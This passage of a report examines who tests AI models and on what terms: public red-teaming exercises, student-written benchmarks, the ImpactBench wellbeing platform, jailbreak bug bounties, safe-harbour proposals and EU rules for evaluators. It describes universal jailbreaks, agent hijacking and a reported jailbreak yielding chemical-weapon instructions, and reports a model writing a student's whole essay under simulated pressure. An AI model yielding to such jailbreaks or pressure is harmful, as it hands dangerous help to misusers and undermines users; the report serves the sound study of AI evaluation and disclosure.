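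At CAMLIS, participants had slightly more say. Besides attacking the software, they assessed whether NIST's own list of generative-AI risks was a useful guide for red teams. The paper doesn't report their assessment, which could have helped others plan similar exercises.

### Are the volunteers representative?

One objection to these exercises is that volunteers don't represent the public, and these participants probably didn't. The NIST pilot accepted any adult resident, but the organisers specifically invited AI researchers, security professionals, data scientists, lawyers, software engineers and policymakers, among others. Singapore's in-person event relied on experts in culture, languages and AI. Japan sent six people from two universities, a national research centre for language models, Japan's AI safety institute and a deep-learning association (University of Tokyo, 2024).

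How much it matters who volunteers depends on the claim. If one volunteer gets a meal planner to recommend peanuts to a person with a peanut allergy, the planner has that fault, whoever found it. But the volunteers' results can't show how often ordinary users would encounter it. And if nobody reports a problem that affects wheelchair users, that may be because no wheelchair user took part.

Picking only the best scorers makes it more likely that a team will include nobody from some groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 457 people would leave it out only about 1% of the time (0.99^457), but a random team of 30 would leave it out 74% of the time (0.99^30). Self-selected volunteers could be less representative than either. Kennedy and colleagues say that the CAMLIS team came from a broad range of backgrounds and cultures, but they give no figures. An organiser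 who wants to find faults should deliberately recruit people from the groups most likely to encounter them, while one who wants to estimate how common a fault is needs something close to a random sample of users.

### Stereotypes in nine countries

The Singapore challenge gave participants more control than the NIST pilot did. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised it. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, the red teamers helped to list the three most important bias concerns in each of the nine countries before the testing began. They therefore partly decided what the test would measure, as well as probing the models. The list built on definitions from BBQ, the bias benchmark with the question about Maria and John, and this may have steered people towards categories that BBQ already had.

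Participants then tested SEA-LION, Claude, Aya and Llama in English and regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* says the aim was to find how far cultural biases show up in everyday use. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports that the in-person event produced over 1,000 successful prompts. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* counts more than 50 participants, so each produced roughly 20 on average.

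Specialists without local knowledge would probably have missed many of these, since a tester has to know a stereotype to recognise it in a reply. The evidence is indirect, however. IMDA counted prompts, many of which may have exposed the same stereotype, and no team of general AI specialists attempted the same task.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second exercise on a different subject, in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether applications leak data. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA official warns that safeguards that look robust in English can fail when users switch language or script, or use regional slang. The same article calls the participants experts, so the exercise involved more countries than the first but not necessarily more lay people.

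### What noise does to the cost

Lay testers may also report a reply as biased when it is only rude, or submit the same trick 50 times. IMDA recommends consulting people in each country on the marking guidelines, so that the threshold for "harmful" fits local expectations. It used software to group the English replies by topic and measure their sentiment. People also read replies in all the languages for common themes, and participants gave feedback on the replies in regional languages. Checking therefore probably takes more human work in regional languages, which English-speaking specialists are least able to cover.

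Noise makes each useful finding more expensive, but it doesn't make the findings worthless if somebody checks them:

cost per new finding = (*F* + *cN*) / (*N* × *v* × *u*)

Here *F* is the fixed cost of the event, *N* the number of submissions, *c* the cost of checking each one, *v* the share of submissions that are valid, and *u* the share of valid submissions that are distinct and new to specialists. Suppose an event has a fixed cost of $50,000 and produces 2,000 submissions, each of which costs $10 to check. If a quarter are valid, the organiser spends $140 for each of the 500 valid submissions. If 4% of those are distinct and new, it spends $3,500 for each of the 20 new findings. Halving the share of valid submissions would double both figures.

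None of the three exercises has enough published data to fill in this formula. Gray Swan (2025) gives more figures for a month-long public competition it ran with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave, succeeded 62,000 times and shared $171,800 in prizes. That is $2.77 in prize money per success, excluding staff and computing costs.

But Gray Swan had specified 44 harmful behaviours, which makes 968 combinations of model and behaviour, with an average of 64 successes each. If each combination counts as one finding, the prizes cost at least $177 per finding. The competition could reveal new ways to cause these 44 failures, but it wasn't a search for kinds of failure the organisers hadn't thought of.

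### Students who wrote a benchmark

People who write the test questions decide what a model has to know. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) reports how 85 undergraduates at Peking University wrote the questions for a benchmark called QuestBench as coursework. The students came from fields such as law, history and literature, and all had completed advanced courses in their own subjects. The 256 questions, all in Chinese, test "deep research" systems, which search the web, read documents and write an answer with sources.

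Each student had to supply an answer, evidence for it and rules for marking. The answer had to be publicly available but hard to find without knowing the field. Students also had to rule out three shortcuts: a web page that already contains the solution, an identifier, such as a book's ISBN, that gives the answer away, and intermediate steps that a system could skip.

The organisers first removed unclear questions and those that a baseline model could easily answer. Two reviewers then checked each remaining question in each of three rounds:

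1. They looked for the answer independently in authoritative sources.
2. They marked sample answers to see whether the marking rules gave consistent scores.
3. They tried at least three different searches to see whether a simple one would find the answer.

If reviewers still disagreed after the author had revised a question, the organisers dropped it.

This is much more checking than the few minutes that each review took for Humanity's Last Exam. Six checks for each of the 256 questions make 1,536 checks, not counting the work on rejected questions. If each check took half an hour, each accepted question would have needed three hours of review, plus the time to write it. The paper doesn't report the hours worked or the number of rejections, so the total time spent per valid question is unknown.

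The questions exposed failures that matter in the students' fields. For one question, systems had to search the published records of American foreign policy for the number of the document on an October 1962 meeting between a reporter and a Soviet intelligence officer. They often found the right volume but chose a neighbouring document about the same two men. Of 1,457 failed answers from four systems, 33% failed because the system couldn't find the relevant information and 25% because it guessed from incomplete evidence. Specialists already knew that models make these kinds of mistake, but the students showed where they occur in subjects such as Chinese law and diplomatic history. The paper doesn't compare their questions with any by lecturers or professional benchmark writers in the same fields.

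At least one answer key may need rechecking. A law question asks for the name of a crime, and models often failed it because they gave a "nearby or updated" name instead of the exact wording in the key. If the official name has changed, a lawyer would probably prefer the updated one. Removing questions that a model can answer also tends to raise the share of questions with faulty keys, although the three rounds of review should have caught many of them.

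The published scores also seem less reliable than the questions. If a system answers each of the 256 questions once, its pass rate must equal a whole number out of 256. The rates for three older systems fit this (15.23% is 39 out of 256), but those for the nine newer systems don't. For example, the top score, GPT-5.5's 57.58%, would fit 19 out of 33. The team may have tested the newer systems on fewer questions or lost some results, so QuestBench is better evidence that students can write demanding questions than of how the newest systems rank.

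Speakers of a language that few benchmarks cover could use the same method. They would do more than the annotators of Global MMLU, who only labelled existing questions. Kennedy and colleagues say that data from the Singapore challenge were useful for building benchmarks. But before a successful prompt can become a test item, someone has to decide what a good reply would be, and another speaker of the language has to check that decision.

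### Turning a concern into a score

The Peking students wrote their own questions, but the course organisers had chosen the ability to test. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) invite outsiders to define the behaviour being tested too. Their platform tests whether models support or undermine users' wellbeing, so it mostly measures how models tend to behave rather than what they can do. Clinicians, teachers, lawyers and affected communities can submit proposals.

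Suppose a housing adviser worries that models tell tenants to leave before asking for the facts. Her concern would become a score in seven steps:

1. She defines the behaviour, explains how it relates to what ImpactBench already covers, and cites research showing that it matters.
2. She describes the user. This includes what the model knows about the tenant, what it doesn't know (the landlord never registered the deposit) and a message that might bring out the behaviour.
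3. She writes an instruction for a grading model that leads to a yes-or-no verdict, with sample replies that do and don't show the behaviour.
4. A language model, Claude Opus 5, drafts "metrics" from her submission. Each metric is one observable behaviour that is either desirable or undesirable. The platform's own experts check the metrics against her submission and revise, merge or remove them.
5. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes three scenarios for each metric, and each scenario gets a teenage and an adult version.
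6. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six exchanges with the model under test. It follows planned moves, such as mentioning a deadline in the third exchange, and tries to make the model fail.
7. GPT-5.6 Luna reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. A model passes if it shows a desirable behaviour or avoids an undesirable one.

Testing ten models produces 60 conversations per metric. If 33 of them include a question from the model about the missing facts, the pass rate is 55%.

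The first edition has 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, tested in 48,540 conversations. Models showed the desirable behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the undesirable ones 53.1% of the time. They did worst on learning, where they avoided undesirable behaviour (such as doing a student's work) only 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student under deadline pressure asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but then wrote the whole essay.

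So far, ImpactBench has mostly given influence to experts from fields other than machine learning. Its open call mainly sought known experts, researchers and organisations. Three existing collections, including one on risks to children, supplied 377 of the 809 metrics, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues don't identify any metric that came from an affected person. They say affected communities can contribute without technical expertise, but a tenant, for example, would struggle to cite research or write instructions for a grading model without help.

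### Checking the scores

The ImpactBench team checked both the grading model and the tests. When the model graded 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict each time in 82.5% of cases. The team's own experts agreed with 70 of 87 verdicts, disagreed with six and were unsure about 11.

Nineteen outside experts then reviewed 18 of the metrics. They made 33 assessments of whether the sample conversations tested the metric properly, and answered yes in 20, no in three and "unsure" in ten. Experts who rated the same conversations often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 across four metrics, all below the 0.67 minimum used in the psychiatrists' study. They agreed least about whether a model had supported a user's learning, which is also where models scored worst. That low score may therefore depend partly on a definition of supporting learning that experts don't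 share.

The grading model matched the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of cases. Only four metrics had several reviewers, so this figure probably comes from 36 conversations (30 out of 36 is 83.3%), all from one of the 26 benchmarks. It is useful evidence about those four metrics but weak evidence about the other 805. Having four outside experts assess every metric would take 3,236 assessments, about a hundred times the 33 made so far. Software can produce another 60 conversations with little effort, so most of the work in getting a valid result is probably this checking.

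All ten models failed every test of whether they avoid intruding on a user's planning, across 420 conversations. Either the models share a serious fault or almost no reply could satisfy the rule, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that the rubric needs an audit. They also report that models less often acknowledged trade-offs or asked about personal circumstances when the user was a teenager. The gap is 6.7 percentage points, but each metric has only 30 conversations per age group, so it amounts to two conversations.

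ImpactBench's main findings also match concerns researchers had already published, such as over-reliance on AI and weaker critical thinking. It adds a way to compare ten models on those concerns. Most of its benchmarks ranked the models much as the others did, with typical correlations of 0.73 for desirable behaviour and 0.80 for undesirable behaviour. The financial benchmark's ranking on desirable behaviour correlated negatively with the others (−0.57), but with ten models and 26 benchmarks, one such result could be due to chance.

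The team could test whether outsiders add something by asking machine-learning researchers to write their own metrics on the same topics, without seeing the outsiders' submissions. Any valid metric that only the outsiders proposed would be one the researchers had missed.

Even a valid metric would not show what happens to people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that passing a test of support for users' independence doesn't prove that users become more independent. The failure rates in their study also don't apply to ordinary use, because reviewers rated the pressure from simulated users as significant or extreme in 71% of conversations. In the Oxford medical trial, simulated patients did much better than real ones, so a clinician who contributes a metric would need to check it with real patients.

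### Choosing what is tested

Outsiders can submit metrics to ImpactBench on any topic related to wellbeing, but the organisers decide which to include. Most projects give outsiders less say. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that even when frontline workers and community members take part in a project, they seldom get to help design the measurements. He recommended asking people who know the work to define success before anyone builds the tool.

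Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, gave the workshop an example of what outsiders can notice. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools for race, ethnicity and sex, but not disability. Givens said that when advocates asked why, they were told that discrimination against disabled people would be too hard to measure. Noticing the omission took the advocates little effort, but they had no power to add disability to the audits.

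An overall rate is hard to calculate because an employer may have few disabled applicants, many of whom don't disclose a disability, and a tool that works for a deaf applicant may fail a blind one. Auditors could still find faults by asking people with different disabilities to go through the application and record where the tool stops them or marks them down. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind told the same workshop that evaluators should set priorities by the possible harm to vulnerable or large groups, not by what is easy to measure. She suggested user tests, surveys and interviews for effects that a benchmark can't measure.

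Givens proposed advisory councils drawn from affected groups. *Reality Check* recommends involving such people before testing starts, so that they and the evaluators define the problem and goals together. It points to a workbook by Britain's Alan Turing Institute in which organisers begin by identifying the groups an AI system is most likely to harm.

A council that can only comment may have little effect, because evaluators can still run the tests they had already planned. Members would have more power if they controlled part of the budget. A housing charity could, for example, let a panel of tenants commission one test a year. The panel might be no more representative than the red-teaming volunteers, which would matter more here because its choice would take money from other tests. The charity could choose some members at random from its clients and publish every proposal with the reason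 for accepting or rejecting it. If it kept rejecting proposals about the same group as too hard to measure, it would know where it needed a better method.

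## What draws people into testing, and what keeps them out?

A tenants' panel that can commission a test still has to find people to write and run it. Some people test models for money, and others for credit or because they want a fault fixed. Each reward attracts different people and encourages different work. Others would like to test a model but hold back because the company's terms forbid it or they fear losing their account.

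### Pay and prizes

Hourly pay rewards time, so it suits careful work that may turn up nothing. In early 2025, METR's *Contractor Software Engineers* advertised $100 an hour, plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour, for completing tasks to provide human baselines. METR chose applicants by their work on a sample task and didn't require formal credentials. Bonuses can discourage careful work, as when METR's payments for success and speed gave contractors a reason to drop hard tasks early.

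In January 2026, the recruitment company Mercor advertised $60–$70 an hour for people with doctorates in biology or the social sciences. Its listing for a *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks* instead offers experienced machine-learning engineers $82.50 per task. Paying by the task rewards speed, but an engineer whose task unexpectedly took eight hours would earn only about $10 an hour.

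Humanity's Last Exam paid for questions that models failed, which encouraged obscure subjects and let through some wrong answer keys. The contest that Google launched with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* in March 2026 rewards whole evaluations instead. Its $200,000 pool provides $10,000 for each of the top two entries in five tracks (learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition) and four grand prizes of $25,000. Entrants can run their tests on leading models through the contest platform, so they don't have to arrange their own access. But Google chose the five abilities, so a housing adviser with a good test of tenancy advice would have to present it as a test of one of them.

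### Bounties for faults

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report faults. The largest AI bounties are for universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) pay for universal jailbreaks that reveal dangerous information about biology. OpenAI (2026) also runs a public programme for other kinds of harm, which pays up to $7,500 according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks that get help with hacking from its model Fable 5, under terms described in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

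| Programme | Reward | Who can take part | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Up to $35,000 per jailbreak | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | A new universal jailbreak that produces detailed, harmful answers |
| OpenAI, biology (April–June 2026) | $25,000 to the first full success | Vetted applicants under a non-disclosure agreement | One prompt that gets answers to all five test questions |
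| OpenAI, public | Up to $7,500 | Researchers in general | Faults that could cause real harm, such as hijacking a user's agent |
| Anthropic, hacking | None | Anyone, without a non-disclosure agreement | Jailbreaks of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking |

If a company paid the same amount for every fault, testers would earn the most by submitting many trivial ones. To discourage this, Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate harmful answers, and OpenAI rejects jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI also accepts attacks that hijack an agent only if they work at least half the time. This rule makes reports easier to check, but it excludes attacks that work one time in ten, which a criminal could still use by trying them on more people.

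A bounty for the first success mostly rewards speed. Suppose 100 people each spend 40 hours on OpenAI's biology challenge and one of them wins the $25,000. They earn an average of $6.25 an hour, not counting smaller awards for partial success. Nobody has a financial reason to share a promising method before someone wins the prize.

### Credit, grants and civic motive

Co-authorship of Humanity's Last Exam can help a doctoral student get a job, but it would be of little use to a housing adviser. This may partly explain why most contributors were academics or had graduate degrees, although the difficulty of the questions would also have favored such people.

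Academic publishing rewards new results, and funders of prizes influence which results researchers pursue. In 2025, ARC Prize offered $75,000 for papers on how to do well on its benchmark, with $50,000 for the best. Such prizes encourage people to solve a test, but not to check whether its questions are sound.

Grants can pay for the slower work. In a call that ran until April 2025, Open Philanthropy, an American funder, expected to give $200,000 to $5 million per project, over six months to two years. Anyone could apply, including people who wanted to found an organisation, though companies faced a higher bar. An expression of interest was meant to take about an hour, and a full proposal two to six hours. For new benchmarks, Open Philanthropy wanted tests of AI agents on dangers that could threaten enormous numbers of people, with tasks hard enough to challenge the world's best experts.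 So a tenants' group could apply, but it had almost no chance of a grant for a benchmark on eviction advice. The call was broader for research on evaluation methods, and Open Philanthropy suggested bounties for beating the scores that companies report.

Some people test without pay. Anthropic's hacking scheme depends on them, as did the public exercise NIST ran in 2024. An unpaid scheme suits somebody who has already found a fault and wants it fixed. It is less likely to produce hundreds of hours of systematic checking, because few people can give that much time without pay.

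### Cost, secrecy and language

Testers may have to pay for access to the model, and they can lose that money. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney, an image generator company, suspended researchers' accounts without refunds, and that the losses soon reached hundreds of dollars. Some companies offer researchers free credits, and Anthropic gives people accepted into its bounty program a free version of its latest model to attack.

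Even researchers with enough money can't always get the access they need for a thorough test. Researchers often want to see a model's internal probabilities, or to use a version that won't change during a study. They can get both by downloading an open model such as Meta's Llama. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers therefore had to choose between models they could study closely and the closed products that millions of people used.

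Testing on dangerous subjects also involves secrecy. Anthropic shows its harmful biology questions only to people it has accepted, who may not share them, so a biologist outside the programme can't check whether the questions are a good test of danger. Some test material may also be classified, in which case only people with a government security clearance can read it. Open Philanthropy expected tighter security to make outside testing harder, and invited research into ways a company could run an outsider's test and prove the result without exposing the model.

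Where people live and what language they speak can also keep them out. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers ordinary security flaws, gives no protection to residents of countries under US sanctions. It asks for "well-written" reports with technical details and steps to reproduce the fault, and such reports are harder to write in a second language. Yet the Singapore exercises suggest that people who speak less common languages can find faults that English speakers miss.

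### Terms of service and suspended accounts

Red teamers use the same methods as people who want to misuse a model, and companies' terms of service usually forbid those methods whatever the motive. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers and found an appeals process for suspended users at only three. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its software plagiarised existing images.

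Longpre and colleagues withheld the other cases to protect the researchers, so readers can't tell how many there were or whether the companies had good reasons. They also drew on informal conversations with colleagues who had gone ahead with their research, which leaves out anyone the terms had deterred and may overrepresent people with a grievance. They report that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but a threat can influence research even if companies seldom carry it out. A researcher who needs the same account for other work has a reason to pick a mild topic over a dangerous one, and they describe that kind of caution.

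### The safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test a model in good faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal one and a technical one. The legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers who follow its published rules on matters such as privacy and when to disclose a flaw. This would protect researchers in the United States, where a company could otherwise claim that a jailbreak was unauthorised access to a computer or bypassed a digital lock on copyrighted material. The technical safe harbour would commit the company not to suspend these researchers' accounts. The company could let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

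The proposal also no longer lets the company make the final decision on whether a researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta had reserved that decision for themselves, which made their existing promises much weaker. Neither safe harbour would protect a researcher from criminal charges, such as those for generating illegal images.

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals couldn't use these promises to protect themselves, because a court or reviewer would look at each person's conduct afterwards and protect only those who had followed the rules. This is convincing for lawsuits but less so for accounts, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs the account for only a few hours, and a later review can't take the instructions back. Checking researchers in advance would reduce this risk but bring back some of the gatekeeping that the proposal is meant to remove.

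### One report for every affected company

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so one company's promise solves only part of the problem. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said he had no standard procedure for reporting AI faults and simply published a paper.

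In 2025, Longpre and more than 30 other researchers proposed a shared system for reporting flaws in AI. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts: a standard report form, legal and technical safe harbours, and a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would pass reports to every affected company and track the fixes. Computer security has had a similar centre since 1988.

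*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, July 2026) presents FLARE-AI, a working website where anybody can report a fault in a general-purpose AI system. Reporters fill in one form instead of many, with six required fields and up to 30 in total. The software then suggests which developers, security bodies and public databases should get the report. The team surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff at Anthropic and Google. So far, FLARE-AI delivers reports directly to only a few organisations, and it can't make a company reply.

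### What companies have adopted, and why they hold back

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, but the limits of that protection remained unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered outside testers comprehensive protection. HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers. They also promise to relax restrictive terms of service and to support researchers if somebody else sues them. Adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only a company's own systems.

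Anthropic's general disclosure policy excludes red teaming of its models. It gives an email address for jailbreak reports, but people who use it don't get the legal protection that the policy gives to those who report ordinary security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no programme. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

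Companies have a strong reason for some restrictions, since criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it. Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks. It says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and asks users to report bad replies inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples, and that Google's form has no place to explain the method. They also suspect that companies avoid creating records that could help someone sue them, but offer no direct evidence that this is why reports go unanswered. Gleave runs a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so he has professional experience of the problem and stands to benefit from wider access.

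The need to fix a fault can justify delaying publication, but Anthropic's biology bounty forbids participants from revealing even resolved jailbreaks without permission. Anthropic's hacking scheme lets participants publish once they have agreed on the timing, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to political pressure, because Anthropic opened the hacking scheme after the US government had reportedly forced it to suspend access to Fable 5. The subject could also matter, since a jailbreak that no longer works on one model might still draw dangerous biological information from another. That would justify keeping the prompts secret, but not stopping a researcher from warning the other developer.

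### Is participation cheap labour?

Critics of open participation argue, with some evidence, that companies get valuable work for little money and keep control of the results. The competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK institute paid an average of about 10 cents in prizes per attempt, across 1.8 million attempts. If each attempt took a minute, that would be less than $6 an hour, though software may have made many of them. Anthropic alone decides whether a biology jailbreak earns a bounty. It may use all submissions indefinitely, including to develop its models, so it gets useful data even from people whose entries earn nothing.

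Defenders reply that paid expert panels exclude more people. OpenAI's GDPval required at least four years' experience in an occupation, and many of Mercor's advertisements ask for a doctorate. OpenAI also vets the members of its red-team network and decides whom to call on. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues also report a strong impression among researchers that knowing an OpenAI employee helped people get into its programmes.

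The defenders are right about these panels, but the credential requirements, not the pay, keep people out. METR paid $100 an hour and accepted anyone who did well enough on a sample task. Paying lay participants can also be inexpensive. Paying the 457 volunteers in NIST's pilot $20 an hour for two hours each would have cost $18,280, about half of Anthropic's top bounty for a single jailbreak.

Pay also doesn't determine who controls the findings. A security researcher might prefer Anthropic's unpaid hacking scheme to its biology bounty because the unpaid scheme lets her publish her findings and build a reputation on them. A tenant who has to take an afternoon off work probably needs the money more. A housing charity could offer both by paying tenants for their time, whether or not they find a fault, and letting them publish their results once the developer has had time to respond.

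## What do governments and laws require of evaluators?

A government has to choose evaluators carefully because it may use their results to keep a model off the market, and the developer may then challenge the evaluators' competence or independence. The European Union sets rules for evaluators in law and in a voluntary code for AI companies. Britain and the United States have state institutes that test models and publish advice but don't regulate.

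### Who should write which test?

A government that needs a test can write it or have someone else write it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares four arrangements.

| Who develops the test | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A state institute | Independence, security, access to classified information | Expensive, and does little to help outside testers develop |
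| A state institute with hired experts | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight | Expensive, and takes effort to coordinate |
| Outside organisations with grants | More testers, repeated results, room for experiments | Less oversight and public accountability |
| The AI company | Expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight |

To choose between them, a government considers the risk and the method of testing. Four criteria concern the risk: what knowledge the test requires, whether it involves secret information, how urgent it is, and whether the people writing it have good reason to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else could check the test. (The abstract promises nine criteria, but the list has eight.)

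The government then rules out candidates who couldn't do the work and compares the rest on speed and independence. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, the government also asks whether a public body would notice a faulty test, and how long that would take.

Thurnherr and colleagues give the example of a test for whether a model can provide detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. The test's developers need extensive access to the model and may also need classified information about pathogens, which rules out most universities and nonprofits. The AI company has access to the model but benefits from a reassuring result. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore recommend that state institutes and related public bodies develop this test in-house.

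The answer is different for the invented tenancy test, which needs no secret information and no more access than any customer has. Housing advisers already know the law and the kinds of facts tenants leave out. A charity with a grant could write the cases with a university that understands sampling and scoring. The company could probably produce a test sooner, and the government might accept it if independent advisers could inspect the cases and the marking rules. The company's conflict of interest matters less here because faults in a test of tenancy advice would be much easier to detect than faults in a test of weapons knowledge.

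The procedure has no fixed weights, so two governments could apply it to the same test and choose different developers. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't detailed enough to work as an algorithm. It also depends on estimates that can be badly wrong. For example, they assume that a study of whether a model helps novices with biological weapons would be fairly cheap to develop, because it involves no lengthy technical process. That may be true, but such a study is expensive to run. The 2025 laboratory trial would have taken almost 24,000 hours if every novice had attended every session.

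A more basic limitation is that the procedure starts after somebody has chosen a risk to test. Thurnherr and colleagues recognise that identifying risks is part of developing an evaluation, but they list only public bodies, academics, independent researchers, testing organisations and AI companies as possible developers. Tenants could take part only if one of these invited them. The team included employees of Apollo Research, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the UK institute, all of which develop or run evaluations. These employees know the work well, but some of their employers could benefit from the grants and accreditation the paper recommends.

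### The EU's power to test a model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The legal text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether a company is complying with the Act, if the information the company has supplied isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale across the EU.

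The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission can get access to a company's AI model to evaluate it. The regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when. It can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company turn off any logging of what the testers do, because the company could otherwise see which questions they asked and adjust the model to them.

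A company that fails to provide access risks a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. The testers' competence could therefore matter a great deal to the company as well as to the public.

The European Commission can appoint independent experts to test models, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through public procurement. It can also directly appoint members of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 experts whose creation it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel's members have backgrounds in advanced AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of technology on society. According to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*,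 they also warn the AI Office about systemic risks and advise it on evaluation methods. A panel member could therefore warn the office about a model, advise on how to test it and then test it.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any such company over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban on recent contracts would probably exclude many of the organisations with the most experience of testing unreleased models, because they got that experience by working with developers. The company being tested can object to an expert, but the regulation allows the expert to be dismissed on that basis only if the evidence is unmistakable.

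The law is stricter about the kind of expertise. *Article 68*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires panel members to have scientific or technical expertise in AI, and the Act applies the same criteria to other independent experts who test models for the Commission. Read literally, this would exclude a virologist who is a leading expert on a dangerous pathogen but has never worked on AI. The Commission could still consult her while an appointed expert ran the test, but the appointed expert would decide how to use her advice.

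### What the Code of Practice asks of evaluators

Companies do most of the testing themselves, and the EU's main guidance for them is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.) Companies don't have to sign it and can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Those that sign agree that their evaluation teams will combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk being tested. The Code gives three indicative qualifications:

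1. a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
2. having designed a published evaluation method for that risk that is either peer-reviewed or widely used;
3. three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

The third qualification doesn't require a degree or a publication, so the list is more open than it first appears. The Code names four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Applying the list to some possible testers gives these results.

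| Possible tester | Risk | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Virologist with a PhD | Biological weapons | Qualifies |
| Self-taught security engineer with five years' work | Cyberattacks | Qualifies |
| Fraud investigator with three years' work | Manipulation | Probably qualifies |
| Specialist in educational testing | Any of the four | Unclear, since the list doesn't mention measurement |
| Person who lost her savings to a scam | Manipulation | Doesn't qualify on that experience alone |
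| Housing adviser | Bad tenancy advice | Unlikely to matter, since this probably isn't a systemic risk |

The uncertainty about the specialist in educational testing is strange, because the Code requires evaluation teams to know a lot about measurement. Under the Code, evaluations must have internal validity, which companies can show through large enough samples, tests of statistical power, blinded annotators and reports of how much annotators agree. A company could still hire a measurement specialist, because the Code's list of expertise is only indicative and the team as a whole, not each member, must combine the different kinds.

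The same flexibility would let a company include the woman who lost her savings. She might notice that a simulated scam lacks the weeks of friendly conversation that made the real one work. But the Code doesn't encourage companies to look for such people, and a company short of time would more likely choose people whose qualifications are easy to document.

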